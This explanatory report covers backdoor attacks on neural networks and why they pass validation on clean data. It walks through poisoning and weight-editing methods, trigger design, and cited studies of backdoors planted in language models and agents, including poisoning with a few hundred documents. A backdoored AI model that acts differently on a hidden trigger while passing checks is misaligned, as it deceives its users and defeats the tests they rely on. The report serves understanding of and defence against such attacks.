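# Why backdoored neural networks pass tests on clean data

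## What a backdoor is and what a validation test measures

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature that an attacker chose beforehand. On other inputs the network works as its user expects. A road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary stop signs correctly but report a speed limit whenever a stop sign has a small yellow sticker on it. The sticker is the trigger, and a photograph of a sign with the sticker is a triggered input.

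Researchers first demonstrated backdoor attacks on deep networks in 2017. Much of the later work takes its terms from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers a person who obtains a network from somebody else and wants to know whether to trust it. People usually decide this by measuring the network's accuracy on held-out examples. Gu and colleagues found that a backdoored network can pass this test about as easily as a sound one, because the test measures only accuracy on those examples.

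### Classifiers, weights and the validation set

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. In a neural network classifier, the image enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. A designer chooses the architecture, meaning the number of layers, their sizes and the non-linear function. Training sets the weights, often many millions of them.

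Training needs examples with labels. A loss function L puts a number on how far the network's output for an example lies from that example's label, and the training algorithm looks for weights that make the total over the training set small:

minimise L(F(x₁), z₁) + L(F(x₂), z₂) + … + L(F(xₛ), zₛ)

Here F is the network, the x's are the training inputs and the z's are their labels. Finding the best weights exactly is intractable in general, so practitioners use heuristic methods that take a lot of computation. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished weights implement. The sum includes only inputs in the training set.

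A network can therefore fit its training examples and still do badly on new ones. To check for this, the user tests the network on a validation set of labelled examples not used in training. Validation accuracy is the share of these examples that the network classifies correctly. In the cases discussed here, the validation set is clean, meaning that it contains ordinary inputs with correct labels and no trigger. *TOP* (2021), a paper on backdoor detection, argues that the validation data can be presumed clean because the user holds it and can inspect it by hand.

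### The acceptance rule and the attacker's two goals

Gu and colleagues reduce the user's decision to one inequality. The user receives a model F′ from a trainer whom she does not fully trust, runs it on her validation set V, and accepts it if

accuracy(F′, V) ≥ a*

The threshold a* can come from her knowledge of the task, the accuracy of a simpler model she trained herself, or a service agreement with the trainer. She cannot base it on the honest model, the one the same training would have produced without the attacker, because she does not have that model and could not train it herself. The threshold can therefore be lower than the honest model's accuracy. If the honest model would have scored 97% and a* is 95%, an attacker can give up two points of accuracy and still get the model accepted.

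Write H for the honest model and B for the backdoored one. The attacker wants two things of B. It has to pass, so accuracy(B, V) must be at least a*. The attacker has to manage this without seeing V, which is less of a handicap than it sounds, since a model that does well on ordinary data in general will do well on a fresh sample of it. B must also misbehave on cue. Let P(x) equal 1 if the input x carries the trigger and 0 if it does not. Then for every x with P(x) = 1, the attacker wants

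B(x) = l(x) ≠ H(x)

where l(x) is the label that the attacker would like to see. The formula compares B with the honest model and not with the truth, because an honest model makes mistakes too and the attacker is not responsible for those.

The attacker's two goals are a passing score, which depends on the examples in V, and misbehaviour on inputs with the trigger. As long as V contains few or no such inputs, the attacker does not have to sacrifice one goal for the other. Gu and colleagues showed that a network can learn both behaviours even when the user has fixed its architecture. They trained a backdoor into a standard digit classifier, and its error on clean images hardly changed.

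### How a backdoor reaches a user

Training a large network takes hardware that few people own, so many users hand the job to someone else. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the client sends a cloud provider the training set, training procedure, architecture and hyper-parameters (settings such as the learning rate), and gets weights back. A malicious provider controls the training, so it can add its own examples and labels, change the settings, or write some of the weights by hand. It cannot change the architecture without the client noticing, and it does not see the validation set. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, call this the full control scenario, in which the user can do nothing until the model arrives.

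*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on held-out applications and finds the accuracy it paid for. But the provider has built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, such as in the last digits of the amount requested, gets it approved. The provider then sells this knowledge to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank's test measured accuracy correctly, but it didn't show how the classifier treats applications altered in this way, because they almost never appear in the bank's data.

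A user can also download a finished model. Here the attacker publishes a model, or tampers with somebody else's, and waits. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined the most popular source of pre-trained networks at the time, the Caffe Model Zoo, which offered 39 models. For one of them the published checksum (a short code computed from a file, with which a user can verify a download) did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned it. They suspected an innocent update, though the episode suggests that few users would notice a malicious one. The scale has changed since then: Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on the sharing platform Hugging Face. (The five malicious models in that scan are a different problem from the one discussed here. Their main campaign hid a Windows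 trojan in the model files, and a backdoor in the present sense sits in the weights themselves.)

The supplier of a downloaded model has complete control over its weights and can change them without retraining. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor in a language model by modifying a handful of dormant neurons, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. The supplier does not control what the user does next. Many users keep most of a downloaded network and retrain the last few layers for a related task, which is called transfer learning, and a backdoor is useful against these users only if it survives the retraining. Gu and colleagues planted one in a classifier of American road signs, and it still did damage after the classifier was retrained on clean images of Swedish signs. *Malice in Agentland (2025)*, which studies AI agents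 (models that act through tools such as a web browser), also treats a backdoored base model as a threat because later training on clean data may leave the backdoor in place.

In the remaining route, called data poisoning, the attacker changes only some of the training data, and the user or a developer she trusts does everything else. Guo and colleagues call this partial control. The attacker may choose the poisoned examples and perhaps their labels, but not the loss function, the settings or the weights. One common method is to post material on the internet and wait for a developer to collect it. Language models are exposed to this because developers train them on huge quantities of public text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors with 250 documents in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion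 parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls only a small part of the text used in the first stage of training and does not know the model's architecture. *Malice in Agentland* describes an indirect attack, in which a compromised web page leads one AI agent to produce bad demonstrations and a developer then uses them to train another agent.

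A user facing this weaker attacker trains the model herself, so she has the whole training set, including the poisoned examples, although she does not know which ones they are, as *NNoculation* (2020) points out. A client who outsourced the training to a malicious provider has only the returned model and a small clean validation set. *NNoculation* uses the term "data poisoning" only when the user trains the model. This report uses it more broadly, because a malicious provider with full control may also poison the data, as Gu and colleagues did in their experiments.

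### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network that classified the original correctly misclassifies the altered version. The result can look just like a backdoor at work, as when a sticker on a stop sign makes the classifier report something else. But a backdoor is put into the network deliberately, whereas Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". An attacker who exploits such a bug takes the network as it is and has to search for an alteration that fools it, so the sticker's appearance depends on the network's flaws. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the sticker first and then makes the network respond to it, and so can choose something inconspicuous.

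In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency (NIST (2025)) distinguishes adversarial examples from backdoors by what the attacker must control. An adversarial example requires access to inputs when the model is used. A backdoor also requires influence over training, but the attacker can avoid having to add the trigger to an input by choosing one that occurs naturally in the intended victim's inputs, as Hu and colleagues did with certain file paths.

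Backdoors and natural flaws also differ in who can exploit them. Anyone who finds a natural flaw can use it, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues stress that their backdoors require a secret key held by the malicious trainer. A backdoor triggered by a plain sticker is less secret, because anyone who learns which sticker works can use it.

Gu and colleagues expected that a fix for adversarial examples would not also fix backdoors. Classifiers work by recognising particular features of an input and treating inputs with those features differently. A network that responds to a yellow sticker uses the same mechanism, so a repair that removed this ability would also stop the network from classifying.

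The other common confusion is with poisoning meant to make a model worse across the board, which NIST calls availability poisoning. The standard accuracy metrics usually expose it, because the damage falls on ordinary inputs and a validation set is a sample of ordinary inputs. Gu and colleagues make the point with an attack from 2016 by Shen, Tople and Saxena on collaborative learning, where many users contribute data to a shared classifier. By poisoning 10% of the training data, an attacker could get the classifier to mislabel a chosen class with a 99% success rate. That is a powerful attack, but a validation set contains members of the chosen class, and the model gets them wrong. Gu and colleagues concluded that such a model would probably never go into use. (NIST lists a further variety, targeted poisoning, which spoils the answer for a few particular inputs. It can slip past a validation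 set too, but it involves no trigger.)

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran the two kinds of poisoning side by side on small images of digits and clothing. In one condition they gave a share of the training examples random wrong labels. In the other they stamped a white square on a share of the images and relabelled those as class 0. These are the results for logistic regression on the digits, with 20% of the training data poisoned:

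| Training data | Accuracy on clean test images | Triggered images classified as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 90.05% | not measured |
| Random wrong labels | 83.00% | not applicable |
| White square, relabelled as 0 | 89.80% | 98.84% |

A user with a threshold of 88% would have rejected the model with the wrong labels and accepted the one with the backdoor. The contrast was not always so sharp. One of Khan and Abusaqer's classifiers, a random forest, lost less than one point to the wrong labels, so that poisoning could easily have passed a validation test, though it also did little harm. The backdoor lowered a linear classifier's clean accuracy by up to 3.3 points, which might have failed a strict threshold. Khan and Abusaqer used simple classifiers, not neural networks, but Gu and colleagues had found the same pattern in networks.

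### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Researchers describe a backdoored model with two numbers. Clean accuracy, which a validation set estimates, is the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. When the attacker wants one particular label, Guo and colleagues compute this rate only over inputs from the other classes. A model without a backdoor would also give that label to inputs that belong to the target class, so counting them would inflate the rate.

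With small changes, the same two measures work for text. Souly and colleagues trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger. They define clean accuracy as the percentage of outputs without the trigger in which the model does not switch languages, and attack success rate as the percentage of outputs with the trigger in which it does.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, trained clean and backdoored versions of several large image networks. The trigger was a small white patch for images of everyday objects and a white triangle for images of German road signs. On clean object images, ResNet101 was 95.08% accurate without a backdoor and 95.01% accurate with one, and the attack success rate was 99.88%. On clean road signs, VGG19 was slightly more accurate with a backdoor (98.95%) than without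 one (98.84%), and the attack success rate was 99.87%.

Qiu and colleagues could report these figures side by side because they had trained both versions and chosen the trigger themselves. A user who receives the backdoored ResNet101 sees an accuracy of 95.01% and compares it with a*. Measuring the attack success rate requires triggered inputs. In the scheme of Guo and colleagues, the attacker holds those inputs and the user holds the clean test set.

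## How training puts a trigger detector inside a normal network

Qiu and colleagues' backdoored networks used the same weights to classify clean images and to give triggered images the attacker's label. The easiest way to see how one set of weights can do both is to start with two networks and then combine them into one.

### From two networks to one

*BadNets* begins with a hypothetical design in which two networks receive the same image. One does the task and the other only detects the trigger. A merging layer outputs the first network's answer unless the second detects the trigger, in which case it outputs the attacker's label. On clean images, this design behaves exactly like the first network alone. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) include a similar attack in *TrojanZoo*, a platform for comparing backdoor attacks and defences. The attack adds a trigger-recognising module to a finished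 network and leaves the rest unchanged. They note that a user who checks the architecture is more likely to catch it.

When the user chooses the architecture, the attacker can only set its weights and cannot add a second network. The detector and the merging layer must fit within the existing units.

Take images of handwritten digits in which the bottom right pixel is always dark. Write c for the brightness of that pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and suppose that one unit in the network computes

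u = max(0, c − 0.5)

The network multiplies u by a weight K and adds the result to its score for the digit 0. On every clean image c is 0, so u is 0 and the unit changes none of the ten scores. Clean accuracy therefore stays the same, whichever clean images the user picks for validation. On an image with a white corner pixel, u is 0.5. Suppose the image shows a 7, and the rest of the network gives the 7 a score of 12 and the 0 a score of 3. If K is 40, the unit adds 20 to the score for 0, raising it to 23, and the network classifies the image as a 0.

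A unit like this can only push images towards one label. An attacker might prefer that the network read every triggered digit as the next one up, which requires it to go on recognising the digit. Let h be the network's internal evidence that the image shows a 3, a number between 0 and M, and let p be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not. Two units are enough to redirect the evidence:

a = max(0, h − M·p)

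b = max(0, h − M·(1 − p))

Without the trigger, a equals h and b is 0. With the trigger, a is 0 and b equals h. If a feeds the score for 3 and b feeds the score for 4, the trigger moves the evidence from 3 to 4, and clean images again give exactly the old scores. Ten digits need twenty such units, and the digit classifier in *BadNets* had 512 units in the layer before its output.

### A loss with two terms

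In most attacks nobody designs these units. The attacker adds triggered examples with false labels to the training data, and ordinary training finds weights that do a similar job, usually less tidily. The training loss is a sum over all examples, so it now splits into two parts. Divide it by the number of examples and write φ for the poisoned share:

loss(w) = (1 − φ) · C(w) + φ · T(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, C(w) is the average loss on clean examples with their correct labels, and T(w) is the average loss on triggered examples with the attacker's labels. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues analyse a loss of this form, with an extra penalty on large weights, in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026). Pang and colleagues write the attacker's objective in much the same way, but with a separate number that sets the balance between the terms. An attacker who runs the training can choose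 this number directly.

Training repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Each example moves a weight between a pixel and a unit in proportion to the pixel's brightness multiplied by an error signal from the layers above. This product is zero when the pixel is dark, so clean examples have no effect on a weight attached to the corner pixel, and only the poisoned examples change it. The same is true of K in the toy network, because u is zero on every clean image. As K grows, T(w) can fall while C(w) stays the same.

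The clean examples still matter, because they keep the backdoor hidden. If the training data contained only triggered examples with the label 0, the network could fit them by answering 0 to everything. The clean term makes that solution expensive, and what remains is to answer 0 only when the trigger is there. (Language models show the same thing: in *SilentCall* (2026), the clean examples kept the bad behaviour tied to its trigger, and the backdoor stopped being hidden once poisoned examples outnumbered them.)

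Few real triggers use a pixel that never varies, so the two terms usually interfere a little. Flynn and colleagues argue that the interference is small because images have so many dimensions. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 1/√d. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so the overlap is about 0.02. A patch in the corner normally has little to do with what separates, say, aeroplanes from cars, although an attacker could choose a trigger that resembles one of the classes.

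Their mathematics covers linear classifiers, which decide using a weighted sum of the inputs, and they checked the main results on a deep network, ResNet-18, with two classes of small photographs. They poisoned 5% of the training data with a patch of two by two pixels. Clean accuracy rose as they made the patch in the training images stronger, because an example with a strong trigger is easy to fit and soon adds almost nothing to the loss. The final weights therefore lie closer to those that minimise the loss on clean data alone. The attack success rate, which they measured with a patch of fixed strength, rose at first and then fell, so making the training patch too strong weakened the backdoor.

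### Spare capacity

The toy network depends on a unit that the digit task doesn't need and an input pattern that never appears in clean images. Manoj and Blum (2021) formalized this as a theorem in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They consider two-class problems in which at least one available classifier labels ordinary data perfectly and the learner picks a classifier with the fewest errors on the training set.

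Manoj and Blum define the memorization capacity of such a problem roughly as the largest number of separate sets of inputs that meet two conditions. Ordinary data practically never produce inputs from these sets, and for every way of assigning labels to the sets, some available classifier gives those labels and still answers correctly on ordinary data with probability 1. If the capacity is at least one, counting only sets that the attacker's permitted triggers can reach, a successful backdoor attack exists. If it is zero, none does. A capacity of k allows k triggers at once, each with its own output. Manoj and Blum describe the idea as "learning two classifiers in one".

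If a linear classifier's inputs have d dimensions and ordinary data occupy only s of them, its capacity is at least d − s. For example, if clean digit images of 784 pixels spanned 600 dimensions, there would be room for at least 184 triggers. The capacity is zero if ordinary data fill a solid convex region and the classifier must be a flat boundary through the origin, because any tilt of the boundary changes the answer on some ordinary data.

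However, data that fill the whole input space do not always protect against backdoors. Manoj and Blum also consider points on a line segment and a classifier that can switch between the two labels more often than the true labelling does. Two extra switches are enough to reverse the classifier's answer at a single point, and a random draw from the segment has zero probability of hitting that point.

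Fitting the clean examples can again conflict with fitting the poisoned ones if the learner gives up some capacity. Manoj and Blum show this for a linear problem in which a wide gap separates the clean classes and the trigger moves an input by no more than the width of that gap. A learner who accepts only classifiers with a gap that wide cannot fit the clean and poisoned examples together, so some training loss remains. This loss is useful to someone who runs the training herself, but a client who gets finished weights from a malicious provider never sees it.

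Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues proved the toy network's main property for linear models in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025). They considered the case where every clean example is zero along some direction, as with an unused pixel, and the attacker places the poisoned example along that direction. The weights then split into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it. The usual penalty on the squared length of the weights splits too, by Pythagoras' theorem, so training solves two independent problems. The solution to the clean problem is the model that training without the poison would produce. As a check, they added an extra input that was zero in every clean example and trained models with and without the poison. On 100 test examples, the two models' outputs agreed to two decimal places.

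One sufficiently strong poisoned example is enough in this setting. When clean data use every direction, Peinemann and colleagues no longer get an exact match, but they bound the poisoned model's error on clean data. Measured against the ideal predictor, that error is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times the model's error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, where n is the number of training examples. For a thousand examples, that factor is about 1.001.

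Peinemann and colleagues also trained neural networks to tell odd digits from even ones and vehicles from animals, with one poisoned example in each training set. Every test image with the trigger got the attacker's label, and accuracy on clean images fell modestly at most. The triggers were not necessarily discreet, though. For the photographs, the pattern that the attacker adds at test time, measured by its length as a vector, was about four times as large as the largest clean image. They did not examine whether a filter on the training data would have caught the poisoned example.

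### The digit study

Gu and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights called filters across the image, followed by two ordinary layers. Without a backdoor it was 99.5% accurate. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They confirmed that this corner was dark in all clean images. They then copied randomly chosen training images, added the trigger, changed the labels and retrained the network. They sometimes had to adjust settings such as the step size to get the training error to settle.

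In the first experiment, Gu and colleagues used the single-pixel trigger to make networks label images of one digit as another, and they tested all 90 possible pairs. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean data, and in some cases it was 0.05 points lower. For triggered images, they counted the attacker's label as correct, so a low error means a successful attack. The highest error on triggered images was 0.09%, when the attacker's label for 1s was 5.

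The second experiment was the all-to-all attack, in which each triggered digit should come out as the next one. These are the error rates in per cent:

| Digit shown | Backdoored network, triggered images | Honest network, clean images | Backdoored network, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
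| 5 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 1.19 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The error rate on clean images of the digit 4 doubled, but that is only two more mistakes, because the standard test set has about a thousand images of each digit. On average, the backdoored network did very slightly better than the network trained without the backdoor. The low error on triggered images is perhaps more surprising, because the network must recognise a digit before it can add one to it. It recognised triggered digits almost as reliably as clean ones and then gave a different answer, much like units a and b above.

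Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that appeared to do nothing except recognise the trigger, both for the single pixel and for the pattern. They found no such filters in their road-sign classifier, probably because the sticker appears at many sizes and angles. But in that classifier's last convolutional layer, three groups of neurons became active only when the sticker was present.

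As the share of poisoned images in the training set grew, the error on triggered images fell and the error on clean images rose, as expected from a loss that weights the two terms by φ and 1 − φ. The attack already worked when that share was 10%.

### How little poisoned data is enough

An outsider would find it hard to poison 10% of somebody else's training set, but many attacks need far less. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) lists the smallest share of training data that various attacks on image classifiers must poison to exceed 90% success. The original *BadNets* method needs 7%, several later methods need between 0.3% and 0.6%, and one called Narcissus needs 0.05%. The paper's own method needs 0.01% or less and lowers clean accuracy by under half a percentage point. In a training set of 50,000 images, 7% is 3,500 images and 0.01% is five. Much of the reduction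 comes from optimising the trigger's appearance in advance, whereas *BadNets* used a fixed shape.

The trigger can be tiny as well, and Pang and colleagues found that a single pixel often gave over 95% success.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a reason why so little poison can be enough. They study a single artificial neuron that can be solved exactly:

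f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The sign of f(x) decides between two classes. The first term is a linear classifier. The second squares the input's distance along a direction u, so it is large for inputs unusually far out in that direction. When the training data are clean, the best value of β is exactly zero, so the squared term has no effect. Adding poisoned examples whose trigger shifts inputs along u by a distance A, measured in units of the clean data's spread, makes β proportional to φA². On a triggered input, u·x is about A, so the squared term contributes an amount proportional to φA⁴. On a typical clean input, u·x is about 1, so the contribution is smaller by a factor of A². This smaller contribution helps one class about as much as it hurts the other, so clean accuracy changes only in proportion to φ².

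A purely linear model has no such detector, and the trigger's effect on it grows only as φA². To cut the poisoned share by a factor of 100 with the same success, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong on a linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong on a model that can learn a detector. In a simulation based on the statistics of images of 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared term and 15% without it, at the same trigger strength. Seddik and Seddik also trained real networks on three image collections and found that, at every poisoned share, an attacker needed a weaker trigger for networks free to learn new features than for those with fixed features.

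The derivation assumes that u already points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik let training find the direction, the result achieved between 60% and 95% of the best possible overlap. They seem to go too far in presenting their work as the theoretical counterpart of an observation by Souly and colleagues, that a larger training corpus does not raise the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model. The formula Seddik and Seddik derive describes training on unlimited data, and the trigger strength it requires still rises as the poisoned share falls, though more slowly.

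Flynn and colleagues found that triggers work best along directions in which clean data vary least. The extreme case is a pixel that is always dark in clean data. Seddik and Seddik's formula implies the same, although they state the opposite in their commentary on it.

Poisoning a small share of the training data does not always work. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) includes two attacks in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so checking the labels would not expose them. With a tenth of the target class poisoned, one attack reached 48% success and the other 2%. In *TooBad* (2026), earlier attacks on image generators had no success with 0.1% to 1% of the data poisoned, while an optimised trigger reached 93% at 1%. For a model that takes both images and text, *BackdoorVLM* (2025) reports that image triggers that had done poorly at 1%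 became consistently effective at about 5%. An attacker who controls the whole training process can use more poisoned data, but for one who can only contribute data, whether a few examples are enough depends on the trigger and the type of model.

### What the trigger looks like inside

Filters that seem to respond only to the trigger are some evidence of a detector, but removing the suspected detector and checking whether the backdoor disappears is a stronger test. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a long list of numbers, and passes information between the patches over a series of layers. An extra list, called the summary token here, collects information about the whole image and determines the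 answer.

Karayalçin and colleagues ran clean images and their triggered copies through backdoored models and averaged how much the trigger changed the internal numbers at a given layer. This gives a direction that represents the trigger. When they added it to the internal numbers of clean images, 93.7% of the images switched to the attacker's label. Subtracting it from the internal numbers of triggered images restored the correct label in 53.8% of cases.

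They then altered the weights so that the network could no longer write anything along r. If r has length 1 and W is a matrix of weights, the new matrix is

W − r rᵀ W

where the subtracted term is the part of W's output that points along r. On average over 33 models, the attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. So the network could lose most of its backdoor and keep nearly all of its ability to classify, which is what one would expect if training had put a largely separate detector inside it. The exception was a trigger that blends a faint picture into the entire image, which partly survived in models trained on a collection with 100 classes.

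The detector's place in the network depends on the trigger. Fixed patches reached the summary token in relatively late layers, because the network first has to recognise different parts of the pattern in different places. Faint distortions spread over the whole image reached it earlier, since each image patch shows the distortion by itself. For a given trigger, the layers were much the same across datasets and shares of poisoned data. Karayalçin and colleagues needed the trigger to calculate r, so a user who only suspects a backdoor cannot run this test as it stands. Their averages also covered only models in which the attack had succeeded, and left out some models trained with 1% poisoned data that had reached only 40% to 70% attack success.

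### Changing the weights directly

Poisoned data are only a way to find suitable weights, and an attacker with access to the weights can edit them directly, without any training. Gu and colleagues did this on a small scale. They multiplied the weights leading into the neurons that detected the sticker in their road-sign classifier, which made the existing backdoor do more damage after retraining. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) built entire backdoors by editing the weights of normally trained models. They needed only a few sample inputs, not the original training data. Across four datasets and four architectures, the models gave the attacker's label to at least 96% of triggered inputs, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than about three percentage points.

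Their method relies on the spare capacity described above. A network without a backdoor contains neurons that react to arbitrary patterns and have almost no influence on its answers. Hong and colleagues found that altering any one of about 90% of a convolutional network's filters reduced its accuracy by less than 5%. They strengthened some of these neurons until they responded to the trigger, then connected them to the attacker's label. The Microsoft researchers used dormant neurons in a language model in a similar way. With this kind of backdoor, the original training set can be entirely clean, so a user won't find the backdoor by inspecting the training examples.

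## The trigger, and targeted versus untargeted misbehaviour

An attacker who can get a detector into a network must also choose the trigger that activates it and the output the network then gives. The trigger affects how likely a user is to activate the backdoor by accident, and the output affects what she sees if that happens.

### Patches and overlays

Most image triggers follow one recipe, which Pang and colleagues describe with a mask, a pattern and a transparency setting. The mask marks the pixels to change. A pixel outside it keeps its value, and a pixel with value x inside it becomes

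(1 − α)·x + α·p

where p is the pattern's value at that point and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern covers the image. A small mask with α = 1 gives a patch, such as the bright pixels in the digit study. A mask over the whole image with a small α gives a faint overlay.

Researchers still work with very simple patches. The triggers in *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (2026), a paper on defences, include a three-by-three block of black and white pixels in the bottom right corner and a single pixel at full brightness in the centre. An ordinary photograph almost never has that block there. A bright centre pixel is riskier for the attacker, because any photograph of a white object may have one. Unless the network learns to detect contrast with the neighbouring pixels, it will misclassify some clean images. Someone looking for a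 patch can usually find it, though a single pixel is easy to miss.

Shrinking the patch hides it better but weakens the attack. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers, varying the patch's size, position and colour, and also tried two subtler triggers. They found that the size of the trigger mattered more than the share of training data they poisoned.

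Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tried two overlays, a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise, on a face recognition network trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. At a blend ratio of α = 0.2, the cartoon looked like a watermark, while the noise was hard to see. No ordinary photograph has that noise spread across it, so clean data will not set off the backdoor by chance.

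The attacker can use a weaker overlay for poisoning than for the attack itself. Chen and colleagues added 115 poisoned images with noise at α = 0.2 to the training data. When they tested the network on faces with noise of the same strength, the attack succeeded 53.74% of the time, compared with 97.43% at α = 0.5 and 1.83% at α = 0.1. Someone checking the training images would therefore have to spot the faint noise, while the attacker could later use the stronger, more reliable noise. The network was 97.82% accurate on clean faces, compared with 97.83% when trained without the poisoned images.

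### Objects, warps and patterns made for one image

An attacker using a physical object as the trigger only has to stand in front of the camera with it, whereas adding an overlay means editing the digital image before the network receives it. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with seven ordinary objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They poisoned a quarter of the training data for a VGG16 face recognition network. Six of the objects had attack success rates of 98% to 100%. With the earrings, the rate was only 69%, and clean accuracy fell from 100% to 92%.

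The earrings failed because of where people wear them. Face recognition networks rely mostly on the middle of the face, and earrings hang at its edge. When Wenger and colleagues placed the earrings on the face, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, and placing the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%. They also found that an attacker can poison the training data without photographs of people wearing the real objects. Real sunglasses and bandanas activated backdoors trained on pictures with digitally added ones.

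Sunglasses are a visible trigger, but hardly anyone would find them suspicious. They are also common, so a validation set of faces may well include some. Whether this exposes the backdoor depends on the trigger set, which is all the inputs that produce the hidden behaviour. The trigger set includes many ordinary photographs if the network reacts to sunglasses in general, but few if it reacts only to one model of sunglasses. Chen and colleagues, who also used glasses as triggers, checked this by testing faces with other glasses, and none got the attacker's label.

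The trigger object can be separate from whatever the network mislabels. In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (2023), the network labels every part of a street scene, and a printed Hello Kitty figure at the side of the road makes it label cars as road. Passers-by would see the figure but would have no reason to connect it with the cars.

A warp moves an image's pixels slightly without adding anything to the image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) lays a four-by-four grid of points over the image, shifts each point a little, and stretches the rest smoothly to fit. The shifts are random but the same for every image. *WaNet* avoids simple rotations and changes of perspective because a camera held at another angle produces these too, so a triggered image could be identical to a clean photograph of the same scene.

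They also trained the network to give correct labels to images with other random warps. On small photographs in ten classes, the network gave the attacker's label to 99.55% of images with the chosen warp. It correctly classified 93.55% of images with other warps, close to its 94.15% accuracy on clean images. So the trigger set was narrow here too, and an ordinary lens distortion would be unlikely to activate the backdoor.

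People find warps harder to spot than patches or overlays, but they still catch most of them. In Nguyen and Tran's test, people mistook 38.6% of warped images for genuine ones, compared with 8.7% of images with a patch and 1.4% of those with an overlay. The figure for overlays seems to conflict with what Chen and colleagues wrote about faint noise, but they were describing examples of one particular pattern, while the people in this test were trying to tell triggered images from clean ones. Someone labelling thousands of photographs for another purpose would probably notice less.

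If the trigger is a fixed patch or warp, a user who finds one triggered image can copy the trigger onto others. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, removed this weakness by training a second network, the generator, to draw a different pattern for each image. During training they also put patterns on the wrong images and kept those images' correct labels, so that each pattern would work only on the image it was made for. On three image datasets, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time when each image had its own pattern. When images had patterns made for other images, the network still classified 88% to 97% of them correctly, depending on the dataset. An ordinary photograph would set off the backdoor only if it contained the pattern the generator would have drawn for it, which practically never happens. The patterns are easy to see, as Nguyen and Tran acknowledged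 in their paper on warps.

### Features that ordinary inputs already have

An attacker can also choose a trigger that some inputs already contain. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) gives the examples of green cars, cars with racing stripes, cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes, and two particular objects appearing together. A picture of a green car looks normal to a person. Nobody has to alter an image to activate the backdoor, so it can activate by accident, without the attacker doing anything.

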